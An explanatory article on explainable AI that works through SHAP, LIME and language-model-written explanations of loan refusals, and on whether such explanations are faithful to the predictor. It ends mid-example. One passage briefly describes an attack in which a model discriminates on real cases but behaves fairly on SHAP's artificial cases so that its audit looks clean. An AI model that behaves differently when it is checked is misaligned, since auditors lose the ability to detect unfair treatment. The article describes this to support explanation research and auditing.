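# Do written explanations make black-box models transparent? Faithfulness, SHAP and LLM-generated text

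## How does a black-box prediction become a written explanation?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a particular output. The model is usually a predictor, a program that has learned from past cases and outputs a score for a new one, such as the probability that a loan applicant is a bad risk. Some predictors are simple enough for a person to read, but a black box is one whose workings a person cannot follow, either because it has too many parts or because its owner keeps them secret. Developers explain black boxes with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Increasingly, people receive these explanations as prose that a large language model has written from a table of numbers.

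The example here is a loan applicant from the German Credit dataset, a much-used collection of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. The applicant asked for 5,096 Deutsche Mark (DM) over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 DM in a checking account. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a predictor on 800 of the applications and ran it on the other 200. It gave this applicant a 70% chance of being a bad credit risk, which was above the 25% cut-off, so the application failed. The researchers set the cut-off low to get enough refusals to study, and 134 of the 200 applications were refused.

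The predictor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose answers the program averages. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of questions about their features (recorded facts such as loan length or savings). Anyone can read one tree, but it is much harder to work out what a whole forest does with one applicant's 17 features.

The usual reason for using a forest is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, which creates a tension between accuracy and interpretability. Some researchers dispute that this trade-off exists for data of this kind. If a lender does choose a black box, someone still has to explain a refusal to the applicant. The EU AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and its Article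 86 gives people affected by such decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### Dividing the credit among the features

The most widely adopted post-hoc method for tabular data is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between the predictor's output for this applicant and its average output. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that gap:

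$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* runs over every subset that leaves out feature *i*. The term *f<sub>S</sub>(x)* is the expected output when only the applicant's values for the features in *S* are known. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in the expected output when *i* is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

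For example, suppose a model computes *f* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent features, each equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The case to explain has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, so the output is 1.

| Features revealed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 |
| *x*₂ only | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 |
| both | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |

With two features, the fraction is 1/2 for each of the two possible subsets. The SHAP value of *x*₁ is therefore ½(0.75 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.25, and by symmetry *x*₂ also gets 0.25. The baseline of 0.5 plus the two values gives 1, the actual output. For a linear predictor with independent features, a feature's SHAP value can be computed more directly as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which here gives the same result, 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

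Order made no difference here because *f* is additive. In a random forest, the effect of a long loan may depend on the borrower's savings, so the order matters and the averaging is needed. It also takes a lot of computation, since 17 features have 131,072 subsets. Van den Bulck and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based predictors. Approximations based on sampling are available for predictors in general.

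SHAP's appeal rests largely on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature a number and add these numbers to a baseline, and they set three conditions. The total must equal the predictor's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the predictor changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The theorem determines how to divide the credit if one accepts the conditions, but whether that division describes how a predictor works is contested.

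LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the case and runs the predictor on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, making the copies closest to the original count most. The weights of that linear model are the explanation, and they hold only near the original case.

### From the scores to a paragraph

The loan applicant now has a probability of 70% and 17 SHAP values. In this study, a positive value pushes the prediction toward "bad risk". Other studies use the opposite convention, so a reader who does not know which one applies will read the numbers backwards. Even an applicant who knows the convention can do little with a figure like +0.135.

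SHAP gives every feature a value, which can mean dozens of values, too many for a letter, so the next step is to keep only a few. Van den Bulck and colleagues rank the features by absolute SHAP value and keep the top three. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, keep four. The resulting attribution table lists the names of these features, their SHAP values and the applicant's own values. With the other features removed, the baseline and the remaining SHAP values generally no longer add up to the prediction.

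The table then goes into a prompt for the narrator, the language model that will write the text. Besides the scores, the prompt needs to include what the features mean and enough context to tell whether a value is high or low. In a football example from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, where the predictor estimates whether a team will supply the Man of the Match, the row for goals holds a SHAP value of 0.134, the team's 2 goals, the average of 1.3 and space for a short description. Van den Bulck and colleagues also supply averages, but only over the applicants whom the predictor approved, because they think a refused applicant cares more about that comparison.

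Their full prompt has five parts: a description of the dataset, a short account of what SHAP values mean, the applicant's profile with the predicted probability and the cut-off, the top three features with their SHAP values, and the writing task. The narrator must address the applicant directly in at most 250 words, without printing the SHAP numbers. It also may not talk about "model internals, algorithms, or training details", so the applicant will get an explanation of the forest's output that doesn't describe how the forest works.

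The narrative that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for this applicant opens with the 70% and the 25%. It lists the length of the loan as the strongest factor and describes 48 months as "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months" among approved applicants. The checking account comes second, and the credit history, which counted slightly in the applicant's favour, comes third. The narrative closes by advising the applicant to request a shorter and perhaps smaller loan and to build up the account. It is clear and even kind, and an applicant would probably feel they knew why the loan was refused.

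### How the writing moved from templates to language models

Early versions of this pipeline had no language model. In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) ran LIME on a neural network's refusal of a German Credit applicant and inserted the output into fixed sentences. LIME gave a current account in debit a weight of −0.41 and a lack of assets −0.16, with negative weights counting toward refusal. The text expressed the weights as shares of the total influence, with 81% toward refusal, including 40% from the current account alone. It then described all nine features in order of size. The researchers concluded that mentioning every variable overloads the reader.

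A correctly written template will not get a sign wrong or invent anything, so some developers still prefer templates. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, rules out language models for the text and assembles sentences by fixed rules so that they stay strictly faithful to the Shapley values. The drawback is that sentences built this way sound stiff.

Small language models came next. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei (2023) asked eight computer scientists to describe charts of feature scores in words, kept the 469 descriptions that passed a check, and used most of them to fine-tune BART and T5, that is, to train these existing models further on examples of one task. During training, the researchers replaced every feature name with a placeholder such as F4 so that the models could apply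 what they learned to other datasets. The models therefore had no information about whether F4 stood for alcohol content or overtime, and could only restate scores.

Burton and colleagues checked 30 narratives from each of eight versions of BART and found that between 25% and 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. Sweeping sentences about "all the remaining features" had these problems most often, and sentences naming the top features had them much less often.

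Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced XAIstories, which GPT-4 writes from an ordinary prompt without further training. The prompt contains descriptions of the dataset and of how SHAP works, the class the predictor chose and whether it was right, and a table of every feature with its value and SHAP value. They asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction, using only the features with the largest SHAP values, in at most eight sentences and with a summary at the end. They chose the short length and the summary partly because research on science communication suggests that both can make a narrative more persuasive.

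*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) takes a more cautious approach. It gives GPT-4o a list of triples, each with a feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, plus a handful of narratives the user has written to set the style. For a house-price predictor, GPT-4o turns the triple (living area, 2,090 square feet, 16,382.07) into a clause saying that the living space adds roughly $16,400 to the predicted price. A second language model grades the result, and the developer can hide narratives with poor grades. Zytek told MIT News (*Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*) that leaving only the wording to the language model limits the opportunities for error. The same article reports that the team hoped to add "rationalization" later.

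### Why narrators also supply reasons

A narrative differs from a table in sentence form mainly because it tries to explain why features influenced a prediction. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a list of feature scores, even in good English, only describes what influenced a prediction and leaves the reader to work out why. They want explanations to have a connected structure and to include causes and effects because, they argue, people understand events through stories. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues accordingly instruct their narrator to suggest briefly why a feature could have contributed as it did, drawing on the language model's general knowledge.

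The loan letter contains several such reasons, including that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". A human loan officer might sensibly give this reason, but here it comes from the text the narrator was trained on. The random forest contains thresholds on coded values, with no concept of a cushion, and the SHAP table adds only how much this value pushed the output up. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such statements assumptions and exclude them from faithfulness, since the table contains nothing to check them against.

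Writing an explanation as a story can also add less obvious claims, such as an order in which the predictor considers the features. Cedro and Martens give a credit example in which the requested amount has a SHAP value of +0.13 and the applicant's age has −0.12, while renting, loan purpose and sex have smaller negative values. In their model narrative, the predictor "starts by looking at" the amount, age then acts as a counterweight, and the remaining features build on that shift. The signs are all correct, but SHAP values are averages over all orders of the features, so they don't show that the predictor considered one feature before another. A reader who takes the sequence literally will come away with a false belief about the predictor.

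### Convincing, true to the table, true to the predictor

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms: plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the model reasoned that way.

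Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This matters for narratives because much of the early enthusiasm for them rested on surveys of how convincing readers found them. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

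*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, provides some evidence that plausibility can mislead. The researchers showed raters 20 pairs of answers about credit and diabetes predictions, with one answer in each pair from a template and the other from a GPT model. Lay raters judged the GPT answers more factually correct than the template answers, while AI experts judged them less correct. The study is small, and the raters hardly agreed about correctness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement reached only 0.02 among the most consistent experts and 0.04 among the most consistent lay raters. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence about which answers were better, and the lack of agreement is a reason to doubt that human ratings can establish accuracy.

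"Faithful" has two meanings for a narrative, because the text is two steps away from the predictor. A narrative is faithful to the attribution table if it gives the same features, signs, order and values as the table. It is faithful to the predictor if it reflects what drives the predictor's output. Most of the literature on narratives tests only faithfulness to the table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the SHAP table is correct, and state that their test also covers the prediction model only under this assumption. Zytek and colleagues likewise define accuracy as agreement with the original SHAP explanation.

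Turning the table into text can introduce errors even when the SHAP values are correct. Martens and colleagues print a GPT-4 story about a refused applicant from the German Credit dataset. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives "in their own house", although the applicant's housing entry is "rent". This kind of error is at least easy to catch, since anyone with the table can check it.

The step from predictor to table can also fail, and readers cannot tell from the text when it has. Suppose a software fault sends the narrator the SHAP values of a different applicant. An accurate narrator turns them into fluent prose with every sign, rank and value correct. Checking the text against the table finds no errors, but the explanation is wrong. The same happens if the table belongs to the right applicant but SHAP represents the predictor poorly. A more accurate narrator cannot fix either fault and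 would only reproduce it more exactly. A narrator that misread a faulty table might, by luck, give a description closer to the truth about the predictor.

The letter to the loan applicant passes the check against the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored it at 100% for values, signs and order. But it also includes advice to ask for a smaller sum, on the ground that 5,096 DM is nearly double the average among approved applicants. Loan size was not among the top three features, so the narrator received the sum and the average but no SHAP value for loan size. The prompt did not include whether the sum had raised or lowered this applicant's risk score, or what the forest would output for a smaller one. The advice did not lower the letter's score because signs are scored only for the top three features.

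## Do SHAP values describe how the predictor works?

The loan letter's perfect score against the SHAP table is of little use to the applicant if the table misrepresents the random forest. Nobody can check this by inspecting the forest directly, so researchers have tested SHAP on small models that a person can work through by hand, and have tried to reconstruct the outputs of large models from their SHAP values.

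### What the exact sum guarantees

The baseline and the full set of SHAP values always add up to the predictor's output, a property that researchers call local accuracy. (*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem is false as they stated it and gives a corrected version, but the sum itself is not in dispute.)

The exact sum constrains only the total of the SHAP values, so it doesn't show that the individual values are right. If an output is 0.4 above the baseline, any list of numbers that adds up to 0.4 meets this constraint, including random numbers with the last one adjusted to fit. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes a resulting problem with predicting the output for a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. The predictions may look good,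 but they would be identical if every individual SHAP value were invented, as long as each case kept its total.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that uses sampling and works for any predictor, produces the exact sum by construction. The total is therefore correct even if the sampling estimates the individual values badly.

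### Two predictors with the same table

Even exact SHAP values do not always show what the predictor does. We can compare the additive model from the previous section, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, with one that outputs 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. As before, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

This matching model has an expected output of 0.5 before either feature is revealed. Revealing that *x*₁ is 1 leaves the expectation at 0.5, because *x*₂ will match it half the time. Revealing *x*₂ as well raises it to 1. The first feature revealed contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 across the two possible orders.

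| At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 | Additive model | Matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of *x*₁ | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| SHAP value of *x*₂ | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Output after changing *x*₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output after changing both to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top four rows contain everything a narrator would receive, and they are the same for both models. The narrator might write that each feature raised the score by the same amount. That is a fair account of the additive model, but in the matching model a value of 1 has no advantage over 0, and only the combination counts. A reader who used this explanation to predict what would happen if both features changed would get the right answer for the additive model and exactly the wrong answer for the matching model. A better narrator could not fix this, because the information is not in its prompt.

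SHAP tables for other cases would distinguish the two models. When both features are 0, each feature's SHAP value is −0.25 for the additive model and +0.25 for the matching model. A developer with thousands of tables could notice this difference, but an applicant normally gets one letter about one case.

The matching model is not a freak. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider any predictor that multiplies together independent features which each average zero. While even one feature remains unknown, the expected output is zero, so the whole output arrives with the last feature revealed. Each feature is equally likely to come last, and SHAP therefore splits the output equally. If the features are 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each gets a third of it, although one is twenty times the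 size of another. (With its features recoded as −1 and 1, the matching model is a product of this kind plus a constant.)

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that, like SHAP, are complete (the values sum to the model's output) and linear (the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations). For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They don't establish how often this happens. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. In the example above, a single run with *x*₂ set to 0 would be enough.

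This matters most when a letter gives advice. Kumar and colleagues describe a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, against an average of 0, so the SHAP value of *x* is +2. Any change to *x* would lower this person's score, but they might try to raise it further because it is above average and appears to have helped a great deal.

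### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

The two-feature example shows SHAP leaving something out, and Marques-Silva and Huang argue that it can also point to the wrong feature. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they use a small decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 only if *x*₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. In the case to be explained, all four features are 0 and the output is 0.

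The researchers use a logical test of importance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The researchers keep only the minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is *irrelevant* to the prediction if it appears in none of these minimal sets.

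Here the only minimal set is {*x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄}. If all three are 0, the output is 0 regardless of *x*₁. Leaving any one of them out of the set breaks this guarantee, because changing that feature alone to 1 would change the output to 1. So *x*₁ is irrelevant to this prediction, though it can matter for others.

Now consider its SHAP value, assuming that all 16 possible inputs are equally likely:

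| Already revealed | Expected output before *x*₁ | After *x*₁ | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 | 1/4 |
| one of *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| two of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted total is about +0.172. The other three features get −0.120 each, and adding all four values to the baseline of 3/16 gives the output, 0. The irrelevant feature, *x*₁, therefore has the largest absolute SHAP value. A narrator who reported these values faithfully would write that *x*₁ was the most influential factor, even though changing it would leave the output at 0.

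Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common this is by checking every non-constant function of four yes/no features, 65,534 in all, on every possible input. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input in 1.9% of the functions, and in only 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input. In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that examples of each problem exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the problem.

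These counts give every function equal weight, but most such functions are very different from a predictor trained on loan data. The counts also assume uniformly distributed inputs. So I would not read 61.7% as an estimate for real systems.

Tests on trained predictors find less severe problems. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checks whether a predictor responds to changes in its features as the explanation implies. For both SHAP and LIME, about 14% of the applicable comparisons broke the expected pattern. The paper concludes that both methods usually identify the top features correctly but do not always capture the direction of change. A 14% violation rate is high for a letter that tells people whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

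### Average contribution or sufficiency?

The obvious reply to the decision-tree example is that SHAP values average the changes in expected output that come from learning a feature's value, and don't measure whether the feature could still change the outcome once the others are known. Learning that *x*₁ is 0 does raise the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when *x*₁ is 0. *Null importance* (2026) draws much the same distinction, between a feature's average contribution across subsets and what it adds when all the other features are available, and shows that the two can differ.

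Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) generalise the point in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They regard explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a dataset, and complain that research papers rarely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people have. On this view, the decision tree does not refute SHAP, just as a skewed distribution does not refute the mean.

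This reply seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but it does little to defend the loan letter. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading SHAP values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average output. A refused applicant more likely wants to know what decided the case and what would change it. A narrator that turns "largest average contribution" into "most important reason" presents an answer to the first question as an answer to the second, without telling the reader.

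The critics have since begun trying to repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problems solely to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of known features, and keeps the Shapley formula. SHAP assigns each set the model's expected output given those features. The replacement rule assigns 1 to a set that is sufficient for the prediction and 0 to any other set. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduced an early form of this rule. In the decision tree, the number changes from 0 to 1 when the last of *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ is revealed, so each of them scores 1/3 and the irrelevant *x*₁ scores 0.

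*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a database theory paper from outside that group, accepts that the critique casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees and proposes other measures derived from Shapley values. So the disagreement is now more about which quantity an explanation should report than about whether the counterexamples are valid.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) answers the objection that the counterexamples are artificial yes/no functions. It constructs a predictor with continuous inputs and outputs, whose expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.5 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second lowers it by 0.5, so its SHAP value, the average of the two changes, is zero. Yet fixing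 feature 1 guarantees the output. Feature 2 cannot change the output once feature 1 is fixed, but its SHAP value is +0.5.

They also compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, using a 0-to-1 measure of agreement that focuses on the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, which has only four features to rank, but around 0.4 on spam emails and zero on the digits. The researchers' conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for iris, but the two scores clearly pick out different features on the larger problems. The comparison does not measure which score would be more useful to a reader.

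The corrected scores also have drawbacks. Checking sufficiency is hard for complex predictors, so the researchers' tool checks it only among a sample of cases, and the guarantee covers only that sample. The scores are never negative, so a narrator could no longer use them to say whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. They also do not distinguish the additive model from the matching model. In both models, guaranteeing the output of 1 at (1,1) requires both features, so each feature scores 1/2.

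### Rebuilding the predictor from its explanations

Hand-made examples show what can go wrong, but not how much SHAP conveys about a typical predictor. Selbæk and Hammer measure this by building a predictor from SHAP explanations. If SHAP values describe how a model uses its features, someone with enough of them should be able to reproduce the model's outputs.

They first compute SHAP values for a set of training cases. For each feature, they plot the SHAP values against the feature's values, divide the feature's range into 20 bins with about the same number of cases in each, and average the SHAP values within each bin. They then join the averages into a curve. For loan length, the curve would show the typical SHAP value at 12 months, 24 months and so on. To predict the output for a new case, they read each feature's curve at the new value and add these SHAP values to a constant. They do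 not fit weights to the curves, so a good score has to come from the explanation rather than from further training.

The researchers ran this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated it over 20 random splits, each time holding back a quarter of the cases for testing. The score is R², measured against the black box's own outputs. An R² of 1 means perfect reproduction, 0 means no better than always giving the average output, and a negative value means worse than that.

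| Method | Intact curves | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

In the shuffled version, each curve keeps the same effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values, so the effect of a 12-month loan might end up at 48 months. The drop below zero confirms that the test depends on what the explanations contain. LIME scores low partly because its method shrinks the scale of its weights. When the researchers allowed fitted weights, LIME's score rose to 0.762 and SHAP's only to 0.823.

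SHAP values therefore carry a good deal of information about these predictors, but much of what the SHAP curves convey is also available from plotting the outputs against each feature in turn. As a control, the researchers applied the same binning directly to the black box's outputs, which gives the average output at each feature value. With fitted weights, those curves reached 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP.

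The curves mainly miss interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, because they are read separately and added up. The two small models are extreme cases. In the additive model, *x*₁ = 1 always has a SHAP value of +0.25 and *x*₁ = 0 always has −0.25, so the curves rebuild the model perfectly. In the matching model, *x*₁ = 1 has a SHAP value of +0.25 when *x*₂ is also 1 and −0.25 when *x*₂ is 0. These values average to zero, so the curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor outputs 0.5 for everyone, which gives an R² of 0.

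Selbæk and Hammer prove a related result for partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output when one feature is set to each of its values. If the features are independent, adding these curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model, and the part it misses is exactly the interactions between features. Real features are rarely independent, so the 20% that SHAP misses here does not measure interactions alone. Scaling and averaging within bins probably account for some of it.

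The 13 datasets do not include German Credit, which the researchers excluded because most of its columns take only two values once encoded as numbers, and a curve through two points cannot distinguish one method from another. The 0.798 therefore indicates what SHAP can convey about ordinary tabular predictors, but it is not a score for the loan example.

A narrative also contains far less information than these curves. The rebuilt predictor uses every feature and SHAP values from many cases, while the applicant learns about three features, at one value each. The letter reports that 48 months counted against the application, but a single point on the curve does not show whether 36 months would have too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of credit-risk models, gives an idea of how much a narrative loses by covering only a few features. The top five of 17 features held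 67.4% of the total attribution, and it took eight to reach 80%. These figures are for whole models, and the attribution for a single applicant may be more concentrated.

Developers could use standard quality scores to look for a better explanation, but some of these scores are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer tested five established scores by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether the intact versions scored better. The intact explanation got a better infidelity score than the shuffled one only 35% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The damaged versions usually did better on two scores that reward giving most of the credit to a few features. The other two, faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity, gave the intact version the better score more than 95% of the time on average.

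### Correlated features

The examples so far mostly assume that features are independent, but features in real data are often related. Large loans tend to have long terms, and a form may record nearly the same fact twice. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate feature can change SHAP values even when the predictor's outputs stay the same.

Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Take a model that outputs 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, and explain the case where they are. The expected output is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with either feature known, and 1 with both. Each feature gets 0.375. Now suppose the data also contain an exact copy of *x*₂, and SHAP treats it as a third feature:

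| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| *x*₂ | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| copy of *x*₂ | – | 0.167 |

The model gives every real case the same output as before, but the SHAP value of *x*₁, which used to equal that of *x*₂, is now two and a half times as large. The two copies of *x*₂ together have a smaller value than *x*₂ had alone. A lender who recorded both monthly and yearly income could lower income's ranking in this way, possibly enough to omit it from a letter that names three features.

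When features are correlated, there is also a choice about how to fill in the unknown ones. Conditional SHAP uses values that are typical given the known features. This preserves the correlations, but it can credit a feature that the predictor never uses because that feature helps to guess one that it does use. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so an unused feature always gets zero. But the predictor then has to process impossible cases, such as a 48-month loan with the monthly payment of a 6-month loan of the same size, and its outputs for those cases are poor evidence of how it behaves on real applicants.

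A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. For tree-based predictors, Selbæk and Hammer compared the two versions of TreeSHAP and found that their R² differed by only 0.0004 on average over many cases, though the difference could be larger in individual tables. Which explanation method did better depended on whether the features were correlated. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots on five synthetic designs with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real datasets.

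### The choice of baseline

Every SHAP value is relative to an average over cases that someone has to choose. In the additive model above, with both features at 1, each feature gets +0.25 if the comparison group has each feature at 1 half the time. If everyone in the group has *x*₁ = 1 instead, the baseline is 0.75, *x*₁ gets 0 and *x*₂ still gets +0.25. Both sets of values are correct. *x*₁ gets 0 in the second because it has the same value in this case as in the whole comparison group.

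A narrative can easily mix up such comparisons. The loan letter compares 48 months with the average among approved applicants. If the SHAP values measure distance from the average over all applicants, the letter combines a score from one comparison with an average from another. The average output may also not match the output for any individual case. The matching model, for example, has a baseline of 0.5 but outputs only 0 or 1.

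The features at the top of the list seem fairly robust to technical choices of this sort. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classed as negative. Two common ways of setting the baseline both ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but could misplace "plot" and "but". *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tests how to encode numerical features. Grouping them into three equal-width ranges shifted about 5% of the SHAP attribution, enough to reorder the middle of the list but not the top. This is somewhat reassuring for narratives that name three features, but a stable ranking can still mislead, as the decision tree showed.

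### When explanation methods disagree

Other methods often rank features differently for the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites the same work as showing that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflicts.

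*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these conflicts are not errors. Two methods may use different baselines or treat unknown features differently, in which case they compute different quantities and need not agree. Disagreement shows that a method is unstable only when the settings match. This is the "different question" defence again, and it has the same weakness when the output goes to lay readers, who see the reasons but not the settings.

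Recent evidence on credit data is mixed. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, applies TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME to German Credit. The methods showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status, which gives the loan letter some support, since two of its three reasons are on that list. For some other ranges of feature values, the methods' attributions differed in size or even in direction. Agreement makes it less likely that a pattern is an artifact of one method, but all three methods could still miss the same thing. They each report one number per feature, so none would show an interaction between features as a separate effect.

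The disagreement was greater in the credit-risk audit. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant). LIME's top feature was home ownership, which SHAP ranked eleventh.

SHAP attributions also depend on the choice of predictor. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* keeps SHAP fixed, compares different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions still differ. This need not be a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. But an applicant's stated reasons may then depend on which of several equally accurate models the lender chose. They may also depend on the explanation method. In the audited credit data, a letter that followed LIME's overall ranking would put home ownership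 first and one that followed SHAP's would leave it out, even though each letter could match its own table perfectly.

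## How is the text checked against the SHAP values, and what happens when they defy common sense?

A narrator can misreport even a correct SHAP table, so each narrative needs to be compared with its table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this comparison in 2024, and the same University of Antwerp group has reused their test in later studies of narratives, including the one by Van den Bulck and colleagues that scored the loan letter.

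### Turning the prose back into a table

A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and records four things about each feature: its rank by importance, its sign (whether it is described as raising or lowering the prediction), its value, and the reason given for its effect. The extractor works without the SHAP values, so it cannot copy the right answers. Ordinary code then compares the ranks, signs and values with the original table, but the reasons need a separate check.

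The rank and sign scores adapt measures of agreement between two explanations that Krishna and colleagues proposed in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). In the narrative test, one of the two explanations is the text. The score has the same form for ranks, signs and values:

$$XA = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j \in E}\delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

*X* stands for rank, sign or value, and *E* is the set of features being scored. *x<sub>j</sub>* is what the extractor found in the text for feature *j*, and *x<sub>j</sub>*\* is the entry in the table. δ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of correct entries. For value accuracy, *E* leaves out any feature whose value the text does not give, because the researchers did not want narrators to fill their prose with numbers. An unclear rank or sign can count as an error.

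As an invented example, suppose a predictor estimates whether a student will pass a course, and a narrator writes this:

> The model predicts that this student will pass. Having no failed classes matters most. Studying 8 hours a week also helps, probably because regular work builds understanding. Frequent absences count against the student, and the lack of family support is a small disadvantage.

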